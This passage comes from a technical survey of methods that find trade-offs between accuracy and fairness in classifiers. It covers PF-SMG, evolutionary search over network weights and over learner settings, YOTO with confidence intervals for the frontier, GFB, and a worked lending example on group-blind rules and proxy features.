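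## How can one training run return many trade-offs?

A sweep over penalties or limits trains a new classifier from scratch for every point on the frontier, and many of the resulting classifiers are dominated. Another approach keeps a population of classifiers, improves them together and deletes the dominated ones during training. The decision maker then picks from the finished set, so nobody has to choose a weight or a limit beforehand. Gradient-based versions move each classifier in a direction that improves both objectives at once. Evolutionary versions make random changes and keep the classifiers that do best.

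### A step that improves both objectives

*The stochastic multi-gradient algorithm for multi-objective optimization* (Liu and Vicente, 2021) develops a gradient-based version called PF-SMG (Pareto-front stochastic multi-gradient) and applies it to fair classification.

Let g₁ be the gradient of the error, which is the direction of change in θ that raises the error fastest, and let g₂ be the gradient of the unfairness. A step against g₁ lowers the error but may raise the unfairness. PF-SMG instead steps against a weighted average of the two,

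g = λg₁ + (1 − λ)g₂, with λ between 0 and 1 chosen to make g as short as possible.

With two objectives this has a simple solution,

λ = g₂ · (g₂ − g₁) / ‖g₁ − g₂‖²,

cut off at 0 or 1 if it falls outside that range. Unless g is zero, a small enough step against it lowers both objectives. Unlike the penalty weight in a sweep, this λ changes at every step.

For example, suppose a classifier has two parameters, and the gradients are g₁ = (1, 2) for the error and g₂ = (1, −1) for the unfairness. A step against g₁ alone raises the unfairness, and a step against g₂ alone raises the error. The formula gives λ = 1/3 and g = (1, 0), so lowering only the first parameter reduces both objectives at the same rate.

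When g is zero, no direction improves both objectives to first order, and the classifier is called Pareto stationary. Every Pareto-optimal classifier is Pareto stationary if the objectives are smooth and θ is unconstrained. If the objectives are also convex, every stationary classifier is Pareto optimal, except that another classifier may tie with it on one objective and beat it on the other. For a neural network, a stationary classifier may still be dominated by another one far away in parameter space.

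Stationarity explains how a population can cover parts of the frontier that a penalty sweep misses. In the lender example, some rules differ only in q, the share of group 1's middle band that gets a loan. Raising q lowers the error at a rate of 0.025 and raises the gap at a rate of 0.25. The two gradients point in opposite directions, so g is zero and every lottery stays where it is. If the lender starts with 20 random values of q, all 20 remain as different points on the frontier, whereas the penalty sweep found only the two ends. The same is true of the quarter circle that Ramirez and colleagues used. However, the step itself does not spread the classifiers out, so coverage depends on where they start and on random disturbances.

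Some of that randomness comes from the gradients, which the algorithm estimates from small batches of data. Each objective's estimate is right on average, but Liu and Vicente showed that the shortest weighted average of the estimates is not. Suppose the classifier has one parameter, g₁ is always 1, and the estimate of g₂ is +1 for half the batches and −1 for the other half, so the true g₂ is 0. With exact gradients, the classifier would not move, because the shortest weighted average of 1 and 0 is 0. With the estimates, g is 1 for half the batches and 0 for the rest, so the average step is one half.

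Larger batches reduce this bias, and the convergence proof requires the noise to shrink along with the step size. Under that and several other conditions, the remaining error in a weighted sum of the objectives falls in proportion to 1/√k after k steps if the objectives are convex, and to 1/k if they are strongly convex, the same rates as ordinary stochastic gradient descent. But the weights are determined only during the run, so nobody can know beforehand which point on the frontier it will reach.

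### From one classifier to a list

A sequence of these steps leads to one classifier. PF-SMG gets many by working on a list:

1. Start with a few random classifiers. The fairness experiments used five.
2. Add slightly altered copies of the classifiers on the list. In the general version, the copies go next to the largest holes in the current frontier.
3. From each classifier, make several short runs of two or three noisy steps. The runs use different batches and so end in different places. Add all the end points to the list.
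4. Delete every classifier that another one on the list beats on both objectives.
5. Go back to step 2, and stop when the list has more than 1,500 classifiers or when any of them has taken more than 1,000 steps.

The fairness version also removes some entries from crowded parts of the list. A run stops when its budget is used up, so it can end while the frontier is still improving.

PF-SMG does not require the frontier to have a particular shape. Liu and Vicente tested it on 13 standard problems with added noise, including some whose frontiers bulge outwards or consist of separate pieces. A version with exact gradients produced somewhat better points, but the difference was small on most problems.

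They also trained linear classifiers with one objective for each group's prediction loss. In one dataset, with groups of 1,182 and 61 cases, a single classifier trained on everyone was right for 79.4 per cent of the large group and 23.0 per cent of the small one. The classifier at one end of the PF-SMG frontier was better for both groups, at 80.6 and 29.5 per cent, while the one at the other end was right for 32.9 per cent of the large group and 85.2 per cent of the small one. These are accuracies on the training data, and with 61 cases the small group's figures may not hold on other data.

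### PF-SMG on census and court data

Liu and Vicente used logistic loss as the objective for accuracy and the squared decision-boundary covariance as the objective for selection rates. Both are smooth and convex for a linear classifier. They trained on 60 per cent of the 45,222 people in the Adult dataset, tuned the algorithm on 10 per cent and measured the frontier on the rest. The classifiers did not take gender as an input.

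Along the frontier, the selection-rate gap between men and women fell almost to zero while accuracy fell by about 1.5 percentage points. In the data, 31.3 per cent of the men and 11.4 per cent of the women earned more than $50,000, so a perfect predictor would have had a gap of about 20 points. Training on samples with equal numbers of men and women did not reduce the conflict between accuracy and equal selection rates, so the conflict does not come from women being a minority in the data.

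Liu and Vicente then compared PF-SMG with the ε-constraint method on 40 datasets drawn from only two sources. Twenty were artificial samples of 2,000 cases each from the same distribution, and the other 20 came from Adult, half with gender and half with race as the protected attribute. The ε-constraint method used 1,500 limits on each artificial dataset and 100 on each Adult dataset. To make the comparison fair, they cut the PF-SMG frontier down to the same number of points.

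The ε-constraint method was slightly better on purity, which is the share of a method's points that remain non-dominated after pooling the results of both methods. PF-SMG had smaller gaps in its frontier, more even spacing and a larger hypervolume. It also needed less computing time and fewer gradient evaluations per non-dominated classifier.

So PF-SMG's advantage here was coverage and speed, not better individual classifiers. The computation figures also depend on how well the ε-constraint method was implemented. Between 70 and 80 per cent of its solutions were dominated, and the computation spent on them is counted towards the solutions that remain. Exact solutions to this convex problem would not dominate one another on the training objectives, so the cause may be an imprecise solver or a change of data between training and comparison. Purity compares the two methods only with each other,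 and both could be far from the class frontier.

### What zero covariance left behind on COMPAS

When the fairness aim is equal opportunity, the surrogate is no longer convex, and the ε-constraint solver found no reasonable trade-offs. PF-SMG produced a frontier. Liu and Vicente used the records of 5,278 black and white defendants and treated not reoffending as the good outcome, so a false negative is someone who did not reoffend but whom the classifier predicted would reoffend.

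The most accurate classifier had a false negative rate of 0.35 for black defendants and 0.175 for white defendants. At the fair end of the frontier, where the covariance used as a surrogate for unfairness was zero, the rates were 0.28 and 0.23. The gap had shrunk from 17.5 to 5 percentage points but had not closed.

Liu and Vicente suggest that the sample was too small to approximate the covariance well. That cannot be the whole explanation, because they trained and evaluated on the same people. The formula itself allows the discrepancy. It gives each false negative a penalty equal to the distance from the decision boundary and gives everyone else zero. A covariance of zero means that the average penalty is the same for all black defendants as for all white defendants, including those who did reoffend. In each group, this average is

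share who did not reoffend × false negative rate × average distance of the false negatives.

The share who did not reoffend was 0.477 among black defendants and 0.609 among white defendants. The first two factors multiply to 0.477 × 0.28 = 0.134 for black defendants and 0.609 × 0.23 = 0.140 for white defendants. These products are almost equal, so the difference in base rates accounts for nearly all of the remaining gap. A 5 per cent difference in average distance would account for the rest.

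Averaging only over people who did not reoffend, as Zafar and colleagues do in the longer version of their paper, would remove the effect of the base rates. The distances would still matter, as they do in the covariance for selection rates.

PF-SMG can also handle more than two objectives. Liu and Vicente treated gender and race as separate objectives on Adult and found no conflict between the two. On COMPAS, the surrogates for equal selection rates and equal opportunity mostly improved together, with a small conflict at medium levels of accuracy. The algorithm can also continue from an existing list when new data arrive. In a test on Adult with batches of 2,000 people, the updated frontiers moved towards the one for the whole dataset.

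### Evolving the weights of neural networks

Evolutionary search can compare classifiers on the real fairness scores because selection requires only their values, not their gradients. *Mitigating Unfairness via Evolutionary Multi-objective Ensemble Learning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2022) applied it to small neural networks with one hidden layer. The networks all have the same shape, so a list of weights fully describes each one. One generation works as follows.

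1. *Selection.* An algorithm ranks the networks by several indicators of quality, with some randomness, and picks promising parents. The best network on each objective that can serve as a training loss also becomes a parent.
2. *Crossover.* Two parents with weights r and s produce a child whose weights are u·r + (1 − u)·s, where u is a random number between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each weight. A second child gets the opposite mixture.
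3. *Mutation.* Every weight of the child changes by a small random amount from a normal distribution.
4. *Partial training.* The child goes through a short spell of ordinary gradient descent. For most children the loss is a random choice among the trainable objectives. Children of the best network on one objective train on that objective, ten times over.
5. *Survival.* The algorithm scores the children on validation data, pools them with the previous population and keeps the best.

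The method is therefore a hybrid, with gradients doing part of the work.

In the main experiment, Zhang and colleagues used cross-entropy and two measures of unfairness that are smooth enough to serve as losses. The measure of individual unfairness is

f = 1/(nα(α − 1)) · Σ [(bᵢ/μ)^α − 1],

where n is the number of people, α is a positive constant, bᵢ is the benefit to person i and μ is the average benefit. The benefit is 2 for someone wrongly accepted, 1 for a correct decision and 0 for someone wrongly refused. The measure of group unfairness replaces each person's benefit with the average for that person's group.

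The experiments evolved 100 networks for 200 generations on eight datasets: Adult, COMPAS, German credit, credit-card default, bank marketing, student results, law students, and a Dutch census. Each run was repeated 30 times. Evolving on all three objectives gave a larger hypervolume than evolving on one or two of them, except for a tie on German credit. This is unsurprising because the hypervolume included all three objectives. On COMPAS, the average was 0.136 with three objectives and 0.076 with the best pair. On Adult, the averages were much closer, at 0.317 and 0.307.

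The comparison with Multi-FR is more informative. Like PF-SMG, Multi-FR adjusts the weights on the gradients during training, but it returns a single model. On COMPAS, the evolved population contained a network that dominated the Multi-FR model in 79 to 92 per cent of runs, depending on how Multi-FR scaled its gradients. On Adult, this happened in only 2 to 37 per cent of runs. Multi-FR without scaling was dominated every time. Most of the evolved networks on Adult were neither better nor worse overall than the scaled Multi-FR models, so the main gain there was having several trade-offs to choose from.

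Some of the choices are poor. On Adult, the network with the lowest individual unfairness had an accuracy of only 24.9 per cent. About a quarter of the people in Adult earn more than $50,000, so a network would score roughly this by giving everyone the positive decision. Giving everyone that decision also lowers the index, because nobody is left with a benefit of zero. Such a network is non-dominated and widens the frontier, but a decision maker would be unlikely to use it.

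#### Eight fairness measures at once

In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues used cross-entropy and eight fairness measures based on counts of decisions, such as the gaps in error rates and false positive rates. None of the eight measures can serve as a loss, so partial training lowered only cross-entropy, and fairness affected only which networks were selected. They used 300 networks, 100 generations, stronger mutations and 15 datasets.

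The hypervolume improved on 12 of the 15 datasets, both for the eight measures used in the search and for eight others. Zhang and colleagues take the second result as evidence that the networks are robust to the choice of measure, but this evidence is weakened by overlap between the two sets. The search did not use the gap in true positive rates, but that gap always equals the gap in false negative rates, which it did use. On four datasets the hypervolume rose for each set separately but fell for all 16 measures together, and Zhang and colleagues do not explain why.

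They also combined networks from the final population into ensembles, which average the networks' predictions. One ensemble used all the non-dominated networks, and others used the best performers, a diverse selection, or those at bends in the frontier. They compared these with five ensembles of standard classifiers. The ensemble of best performers ranked first overall on a combined score for error and the eight fairness measures, and it beat all five standard ensembles on 11 of the 15 datasets. Other methods did better on accuracy alone.

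An ensemble combines classifiers with different trade-offs into one classifier, which is not guaranteed to be on the frontier. Averaging the members' predictions and then applying a cut-off can produce a larger selection-rate gap than any member has on its own. This can't happen if one of the classifiers is chosen at random for each applicant, because the gap is then at most the average of the members' gaps.

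### Evolving the settings of a standard learner

In *How fair can we go in machine learning?*, Valdivia, Sánchez-Monedero and Casillas (2020) evolved only the settings of ordinary training software, which then fitted the classifiers' parameters. For logistic regression, these settings were the maximum number of iterations, the stopping tolerance, the strength and type of regularisation, and the weight on each outcome. For decision trees, they were the splitting criterion, the maximum depth, the minimum number of cases needed for a split, the maximum number of leaves, and the weight on each outcome.

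The search used NSGA-II, a widely used evolutionary algorithm that sorts solutions into layers. The first layer holds the non-dominated solutions, the second holds those that are non-dominated once the first is removed, and so on. The algorithm fills the next generation from the first layer down, and when a layer doesn't fit entirely, it prefers the solutions in less crowded parts of that layer. Valdivia and colleagues ran it with 50 classifiers per generation for 300 generations, ten times per dataset, on Adult, German credit, two versions of the COMPAS data and a small set of firefighters' promotion exams. The fairness score was the gap in false positive rates. The error was one minus the geometric mean of the true positive and true negative rates, so a classifier could not score well by ignoring the rarer outcome.

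On Adult, trees did much better than logistic regression. Averaged over the ten runs, the most accurate trees had an error of 0.182 and a gap of 0.072 on test data, and the trees in the middle of the frontier had an error of 0.222 and a gap of 0.046. The most accurate logistic regressions had an error of 0.228 and a gap of 0.239. On the other datasets, except the promotion exams, logistic regression could be slightly more accurate, but trees lost less accuracy as they became fairer.

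Valdivia and colleagues also compared the trees with the COMPAS tool itself at the same level of error:

| Data | Gap of COMPAS | Gap of evolved trees | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any rearrest | 0.148 | 0.099 | 33% |
| Rearrest for a violent crime | 0.139 | 0.099 | 29% |

They describe these as improvements of 67 and 71 per cent, but those are the shares of the gap that remain. The same mistake affects their other percentages for fairness. On Adult, for instance, moving a quarter of the way along the trees' frontier closed 19 per cent of the gap, not 81 per cent. The method did find fairer trees without losing accuracy, but the effect is less than half the size they report.

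The results also show how a search can overfit the data it uses for selection. Each run trains about 15,000 classifiers and evaluates them all on the same validation set, which for German credit has fewer than 200 people. Some classifiers will look fair by luck, and the search is more likely to select them. On the first COMPAS dataset, the most accurate logistic regressions had an average gap of 0.108 on validation data but 0.386 on test data. The fairest trees on Adult had a gap of 0.0003 on validation data and 0.008 on test data.

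Fairer trees were also larger. On Adult, the average number of leaves rose from 96 at the accurate end of the frontier to 946 at the fair end. Valdivia and colleagues had chosen trees partly because people can read them, but a person can hardly read a tree with 946 leaves.

Evolving the settings, unlike evolving the weights, limits the search to trees that the standard software produces under some combination of settings. As Valdivia and colleagues note, this excludes many possible trees, and it can exclude fairer ones because the software's splitting rule ignores fairness.

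d'Aloisio, Hort and colleagues (2026), in *FairRF*, extend this approach to random forests, which combine many decision trees. Their version of NSGA-II evolves five settings of the forest and the share of protected-attribute values to flip in the training data, from 10 to 100 per cent. With a flip rate of 50 per cent, the attribute becomes pure noise and the forest can learn nothing from it directly. At 100 per cent, the forest learns each group's pattern under the other group's label. The search compares forests on accuracy and the selection-rate gap. In tests against 26 alternatives in 11 combinations of dataset and protected attribute, d'Aloisio and colleagues report significantly better fairness than unmodified classifiers at similar predictive performance. The whole search space has only 13,230 combinations, so someone with enough computing time could simply try them all.

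### Cost, real fairness scores and convergence

| | PF-SMG | Evolving network weights | Evolving a learner's settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models in the experiments | linear classifiers | small neural networks | logistic regression, trees |
| Size of one run | up to about 1,500 classifiers, 1,000 steps each | 100 networks, 200 generations | 50 classifiers, 300 generations |
| How fairness enters | gradient of a smooth surrogate | selection, plus gradients where available | selection only |
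| Proof of convergence | to a single point, for convex objectives | none given | none given |

All three methods count as one run, but a single run can require much more computation than a sweep. Evolving the weights takes roughly 20,000 short training sessions, and evolving the settings takes about 15,000 complete ones, compared with 20 complete sessions for a sweep of 20 penalty weights. The population methods are practical here because the models are tiny. PF-SMG reduces computation by using gradients, but it still has to store every classifier on its list. For a network with ten million parameters at four bytes each, 1,500 copies would take up 60 gigabytes. *APFEx* and the other recent gradient-based methods described below address different parts of this problem.

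Liu and Vicente argue that evolutionary algorithms such as NSGA-II are slow in practice because they don't use gradients. This criticism applies less to Zhang and colleagues' method, which also trains its networks by gradient descent. None of these experiments compares PF-SMG directly with evolutionary search, so they don't show which finds better classifiers for the same computing time.

Evolutionary search has a clear advantage when the fairness score jumps, because it can select on the selection-rate gap itself. PF-SMG depends on a surrogate, with the consequences seen on COMPAS. But evolutionary search is more sensitive to chance. With 100 people from a group in the validation data, changing one decision moves that group's selection rate by a full percentage point, and a search over thousands of classifiers will pick up many such accidents. The two approaches could be combined. Liu and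 Vicente prune PF-SMG's list of classifiers using the surrogates, but pruning doesn't need gradients, so it could use the real gaps instead.

The convergence theory favours PF-SMG, but by less than the table may suggest. Liu and Vicente also object that evolutionary algorithms have no convergence guarantee under reasonable assumptions. Their own guarantee for PF-SMG covers only the steps that lead to one point. They know of no method with a convergence result for the whole frontier, unless it evaluates the objectives practically everywhere. A PF-SMG list could therefore contain only good classifiers and still miss a whole section of the class frontier. The guarantee also does not cover other model classes, and Wilms and Heitz point out that such methods do not establish optimality among all conceivable classifiers.

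Recent gradient-based work has taken two approaches. *APFEx* (2025) switches between several ways of choosing a descent direction during training. It is designed for intersectional fairness, so it minimises prediction error together with unfairness between groups such as black women, which are defined by more than one attribute. Celik and colleagues use no population and instead train a network that takes the weights as an input. It takes about as much computation to train as an ordinary network, and they prove that solutions to their training problem are Pareto stationary.

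## Can a single model cover every trade-off?

A sweep over penalties takes training time, and a population of classifiers needs memory. A single model that can be adjusted after training avoids most of both. Taufiq and colleagues use a network that takes the penalty weight λ as an input, and they estimate from held-out data how good the trade-off could be. Sakata and Fukuchi instead train a single scoring model and change its cut-offs afterwards.

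### Training on random weights

Taufiq and colleagues use a network called YOTO, named after Dosovitskiy and Djolonga's *You Only Train Once*. The original experiments covered image compression, style transfer and a type of generative model, not fairness. In compression, the trade-off is between file size and picture quality. Dosovitskiy (2020), in *Optimizing Multiple Loss Functions with Loss-Conditional Training*, reasons that models trained with different loss weights solve closely related problems, so they could share much of what they learn. *Training Over a Distribution of Hyperparameters for Enhanced Performance and Adaptability* (2024) applies the same idea to classification problems where one outcome is rare.

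Where an ordinary sweep minimises the weighted sum for one λ at a time, YOTO minimises its average over random values of λ:

E_λ [ cross-entropy(h_θ(·, λ)) + λ · U(h_θ(·, λ)) ].

For the selection-rate gap, the surrogate U is the absolute difference between the two groups' average predicted probabilities. Each training step draws a new λ, feeds it to the network along with a batch of data, and uses the same λ in the loss. After training, the user can set λ to any value in the range.

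Taufiq and colleagues draw λ from a log-uniform distribution between 10⁻⁶ and 10, so each tenfold range is equally likely. About four batches in seven therefore have a λ below 0.01, where fairness has little weight, and only one in seven has a λ above 1.

λ enters the network through feature-wise linear modulation (FiLM). Two small networks turn λ into a scale σ(λ) and a shift μ(λ), and a layer's output f becomes

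σ(λ) · f + μ(λ).

All trade-offs share the main network's weights, and only the scales and shifts change. For photographs, the scales and shifts apply to several layers. For Adult and COMPAS, the main model is a logistic regression, and λ changes only the scale and shift of its final score s(x). As long as the scale is positive, the model ranks people in the same order at every λ, and changing λ only moves the cut-off on s(x). A separately trained logistic regression with a high λ could put less weight on a feature such as postcode that mostly reveals the group. The shared model cannot lower that weight at high λ without lowering it at every λ.

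YOTO also inherits the weakness of weighted sums. In the lender example, a perfectly trained YOTO model would jump from one end of the frontier to the other at λ = 0.1.

YOTO takes much less time to train than a sweep of ordinary models. On Jigsaw, a dataset of online comments, one ordinary model took about 310 minutes to train, so a sweep of 40 would take more than eight days. YOTO took about 320 minutes. The confidence intervals typically require training two more ordinary models, which reduces the saving from about 39-fold to 13-fold.

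### Confidence intervals for the class frontier

Taufiq and colleagues use calibration data held out from training to estimate limits for the class frontier τ*(ψ), the smallest fairness violation possible at a required accuracy ψ.

An upper limit needs only one classifier. Suppose that at some λ the model has an accuracy of 0.70 and a selection-rate gap of 0.12 on 2,000 calibration cases, 800 of them from the smaller group. Hoeffding's inequality bounds how far an average is likely to be from its expected value. With 97.5 per cent confidence, it gives

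accuracy ≥ 0.70 − √(log(2/0.05) / (2 × 2,000)) ≈ 0.67.

For the gap, each of the 800 people is paired with a random member of the other group, and the inequality is applied to the average difference in their decisions. This gives an upper limit of about 0.12 + 0.105 = 0.225, also with 97.5 per cent confidence. Both limits hold together with at least 95 per cent confidence, and then τ*(0.67) is at most 0.225. This is true even if the model is badly trained, because a better one could only make τ* smaller.

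Hoeffding's inequality gives wide intervals. Taufiq and colleagues also tried Bernstein's inequality, which uses the variance, as well as the bootstrap and a normal approximation, which are both valid only for large samples. These three gave informative intervals with as few as 500 calibration cases on COMPAS and 1,000 on the other datasets.

A lower limit is harder because it is a claim about every classifier in the class. It depends on the model's unknown shortfall,

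Δ(h) = Φ(h) − τ*(accuracy(h)),

where Φ(h) is the model's own fairness violation. The lower limit for τ* is the lower limit for Φ(h) minus Δ(h). To estimate Δ, Taufiq and colleagues train a few ordinary models with random values of λ and take the largest margin by which any of them beats YOTO on the calibration data. If none does, they set Δ to zero. This can reveal a shortfall but cannot rule one out, since all the models may miss the same better classifier.

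Taufiq and colleagues also prove that Δ shrinks as the training data grow. They assume that the model class is not too complex and that τ* has no jumps, which excludes the lender's class of three rules. Their proof is for a classifier that exactly minimises the real violation on the training data subject to a required accuracy. YOTO minimises a surrogate instead, so the proof does not cover it directly.

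The intervals assume that the calibration cases are drawn independently from the population of interest. The 95 per cent confidence level applies to a single point, not to the whole curve at once, and only when λ is chosen without looking at the calibration data. Choosing λ on those data to reach a desired accuracy introduces a selection error that the formulas do not include.

Calibration data may also lack the protected attribute for most people. Taufiq and colleagues tested this with 50 people whose group was known and 2,000 to 2,500 whose group a model predicted. When those predictions were less than 90 per cent accurate, treating them as correct gave intervals that did not contain some of the measured trade-offs. Using the 50 known cases to estimate the resulting error gave wider but more reliable intervals.

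### Results on four datasets

The experiments used the Adult, COMPAS, CelebA and Jigsaw datasets. CelebA has 202,599 photographs of celebrities, and the task was to predict whether the person is smiling, with gender as the protected attribute. The Jigsaw task was to identify toxic comments among 107,106 that mention either men or women. The fairness scores were the selection-rate gap, the true-positive-rate gap, and equalised odds, which averages the gaps in true and false positive rates.

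The trade-offs differed between datasets. Near-perfect fairness was much easier to reach on Jigsaw than on COMPAS, and on CelebA the selection-rate gap rose sharply once accuracy passed 90 per cent.

A result above the upper limit is probably suboptimal, because the model class very likely contains a fairer classifier that is at least as accurate. Taufiq and colleagues counted such results for seven other methods, then repeated the count while allowing for sampling error in each method's own results:

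| Method | Above the upper limit | Allowing for sampling error |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 45% | 20% |
| Post-processing | 35% | 23% |
| Log-sigmoid penalty | 33% | 25% |
| Reductions | 21% | 18% |
| Linear penalty | 14% | 11% |
| Kernel density penalty | 3% | 0% |
| Separate models with YOTO's penalty | 2% | 2% |

YOTO's own results all fell inside the intervals, but this is not evidence in its favour, because the intervals are built around them.

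The last row comes closest to testing whether one shared model performs worse than separate ones. Taufiq and colleagues cite a proof by Dosovitskiy and Djolonga that a sufficiently large conditional model can match them. But Sakata and Fukuchi point out that in the original experiments the shared network typically had to be about twice as wide.

On Adult, the single model did worse than separate models. Before the adjustment for Δ, 54 per cent of the separate models' results for equalised odds and 25 per cent for the selection-rate gap were below, and so better than, the intervals' lower limit. After the adjustment, none were. The loss may come from the single model's shared score, since separate logistic regressions can change their feature weights with λ.

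On Jigsaw, YOTO often did better. For the true-positive-rate gap, 53 per cent of the separate models' results were above the upper limit of the intervals. On CelebA, all the separate models' results fell inside the intervals, so any difference was too small to detect. The comparison is not exact, because the separate models used weights spread uniformly from 0 to 10, while YOTO was trained mostly on small weights.

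The COMPAS results are unclear. Taufiq and colleagues write that YOTO did better there on equalised odds, but in their table 80 per cent of the separate models' results fall below the lower limit, even after an adjustment based on five extra models. If 80 per cent of such models were that good, five random ones would almost certainly have included one that lowered the limit, so the table may contain a misprint. In another table for the same task, which uses Bernstein's inequality, only 10 per cent fall below the limit.

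Taufiq and colleagues also tested YOTO on artificial data for which they could calculate the true frontier. YOTO followed it closely, and all four kinds of interval contained it. But these data had only one feature, and moving a cut-off on that feature produced the frontier. A shared score loses nothing in this setting, so the test could not reveal the problem that may have affected the results on Adult.

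### Training a score whose cut-offs can move

Some methods described as controllable still need a new run for each trade-off. *Controllable Pareto Trade-off between Fairness and Accuracy* (2025), for example, takes a preference between fairness and accuracy before training and returns one solution.

Sakata and Fukuchi's method, Guidance to Fairest-Boundary (GFB), lets users adjust the trade-off after training. It builds on FairBayes, a post-processing method that estimates each person's success probability p and accepts people whose p is above their group's cut-off. A single number moves the two groups' cut-offs in opposite directions, from one half, which is most accurate, to the values that give equal selection rates. If the limit on the gap in selection rates changes, a binary search finds the number that meets it, and the model stays the same. GFB keeps this procedure but trains the model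 differently, learning a representation of the features and a score computed from it.

The reasoning starts from a formula for the accuracy gained by relaxing the limit from zero to δ:

accuracy(δ) = accuracy(0) + E[ 1{decision changes} · |2p − 1| ].

In the lender example, removing the limit changes the decisions for group 1's middle band, which is one eighth of all applicants. With p = 0.6, the gain is 0.125 × 0.2 = 0.025. The gain is larger when the people whose decisions change have values of p far from one half and close to the parity cut-off. GFB therefore penalises the distance between their scores and that cut-off, and adds the ordinary prediction loss to keep the representation informative. At the same time, a second optimisation fits the score to predict as well as possible from the current representation.

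The formula gives the accuracy gained by relaxing the limit, but not the accuracy at each point on the frontier. If p in the lender's middle band were 0.7 instead of 0.6, the gain would double to 0.05. But accuracy at parity would fall from 0.6875 to 0.675, while the highest accuracy would rise from 0.7125 to 0.725. A larger gain can therefore come partly from lower accuracy at parity. The case for GFB rests mainly on its experiments.

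Sakata and Fukuchi compared five methods, each with ten trade-offs and five runs per dataset. EPO and FairBiNN train a separate network for every trade-off. EPO aims for a chosen ratio between the two losses, and FairBiNN trains some layers for accuracy and others for fairness. The photographs in CelebA had "attractive" as the outcome this time, and those in UTKFace had age 30 or over. The average hypervolumes, where higher is better, were:

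| Dataset | YOTO | FairBayes | GFB | EPO | FairBiNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 0.607 | 0.726 | 0.820 | 0.773 | 0.692 |
| UTKFace | 0.748 | 0.820 | 0.858 | 0.846 | 0.888 |
| Adult | 0.649 | 0.785 | 0.801 | 0.724 | 0.755 |
| COMPAS | 0.644 | 0.760 | 0.816 | 0.819 | 0.841 |

GFB had the best average on CelebA and Adult, and FairBiNN on the other two. On average, GFB beat FairBayes on all four datasets, but the median difference on COMPAS was only 0.002, so a minority of the runs account for most of the advantage there. Sakata and Fukuchi also measured how far each method's worst trade-offs fell short. GFB had the best average on all four datasets by this measure, though YOTO did slightly better than GFB in most of the CelebA runs.

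YOTO came last on hypervolume on every dataset, but EPO and FairBiNN use different training procedures, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of using one conditional model instead of separate ones. Sakata and Fukuchi also selected the GFB and FairBayes models by their hypervolume on validation data, but the YOTO model by its validation loss, because calculating its hypervolume at every stage would have required too much computation. They do not report giving the YOTO network the extra width it typically needs. A fairer test would train the same architecture with the same penalty and weights, both as one shared model and as separate models, and then repeat the shared version at a larger size.

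Training GFB on CelebA took about 50 minutes, compared with 30 for YOTO. Covering ten trade-offs would take about 6 hours with FairBiNN and 13 with EPO. Changing GFB's cut-offs took about 0.05 seconds. GFB's scores are the same for every trade-off, so it made the test predictions for all ten in 5.6 seconds, while YOTO took 5.0 seconds for each.

GFB needs each person's group when it makes a decision, because the cut-offs differ by group, whereas YOTO, as Taufiq and colleagues define it, needs only the features and λ. GFB also handles only two groups and does not yet support equalised odds.

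## What does fixing a model class leave out?

A trained frontier can fall short of the full one for six reasons. One is having no access to each person's group, which rules out GFB. Some of the six shrink the model class, so no amount of data or computing time can produce the missing rules. The others leave the class unchanged but keep training from finding its best models.

| Reason | Effect | Possible remedy |
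|---|---|---|
| Form of the model (linear, tree, network) | shrinks the class | a more flexible model |
| No access to the protected attribute | shrinks the class | features that reveal the group |
| Deterministic rules only | shrinks the class | lotteries or a finer score |
| Surrogate objectives | training misses the best members | better-matched surrogates, or selection on the real scores |
| Imperfect optimisation | training misses the best members | more runs or a better algorithm |
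| Finite data | training misses the best members | more data |

Wang and colleagues point out that the right remedy depends on the cause. If a model class fits one group badly, more data on that group will not help. If many of a group's features are missing, collecting them helps more than using a more complex model. The remedies can also conflict. A more flexible model has a better class frontier, but it needs more data and is often harder to train, so its trained frontier may be worse.

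### A lender who cannot see the group

The lender who sees both band and group has the frontier accuracy = 0.6875 + 0.1 × gap. Suppose the lender may now use only the band. A rule then consists of three acceptance probabilities, t for the top band, m for the middle and b for the bottom, which apply to both groups. The selection rates are

- group 1: 0.50t + 0.25m + 0.25b
- group 0: 0.25t + 0.25m + 0.50b,

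so the gap is 0.25 × |t − b|. The middle band has no effect on it, because it holds a quarter of each group. Over both groups together, the bands hold 37.5, 25 and 37.5 per cent of applicants, and the accuracy is

0.375 × (0.2 + 0.6t) + 0.25 × (0.4 + 0.2m) + 0.375 × (0.7 − 0.4b) = 0.4375 + 0.225t + 0.05m − 0.15b.

The best choice for the middle band is m = 1. If t is at least b, a gap of g means b = t − 4g, and the accuracy becomes 0.4875 + 0.075t + 0.6g. This is highest at t = 1, which gives

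accuracy = 0.5625 + 0.6 × gap, for gaps from 0 to 0.25.

Rules with b above t are less accurate at every gap. The two frontiers meet at a gap of 0.25, since the most accurate rule ignores the group. At a gap of zero, the group-blind lender has to treat the top and bottom bands alike, and its best option is to accept everyone. Removing the gap therefore lowers accuracy by 15 percentage points instead of 2.5.

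A second feature can remove this difference. Suppose the lender also knows whether an applicant lives in the north or the south of the city, and that location doesn't help predict repayment once the band is known. If all of group 1 lives in the north and all of group 0 in the south, refusing the northern middle band is the same as refusing group 1's middle band. The lender can then reach every point on the group-aware frontier while remaining formally group-blind.

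Most features reveal the group only in part. If the same share of each group lives in "its" half of the city, the cost of removing the gap is:

| Share living in the group's own half | Accuracy lost at a gap of zero |
|---|---|
| 50% (no information) | 15.0 points |
| 60% | 10.5 points |
| 80% | 5.1 points |
| 90% | 3.6 points |
| 100% | 2.5 points |

At 80 per cent, the lender could treat northerners as group 1 and refuse their middle band. That loses 2.5 points but leaves a gap of 0.10, because a fifth of group 1's middle band lives in the south and keeps its loans, while a fifth of group 0's lives in the north and loses them. *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (2026) proves that such substitutions generally fail, so a rule that is fair with respect to a guessed attribute may be unfair with respect to the true one. To close the remaining gap, the lender has to accept two in seven of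 the southern bottom band, which loses another 2.6 points.

The resulting rule treats some members of group 0 badly. A northerner from group 0 with a 0.6 chance of repaying gets no loan, while a southerner with a 0.3 chance of repaying gets one with probability 2/7. Five per cent of group 0 lose a loan that the unconstrained rule would have given them.

### Proxies for the group

*Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* (Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley, 2017) examines this problem for methods that use the protected attribute in training but not in the finished classifier, such as the covariance method of Zafar and colleagues. These methods appeal to practitioners because American employment law restricts both decisions that rely explicitly on a protected characteristic and unjustified disparate impact.

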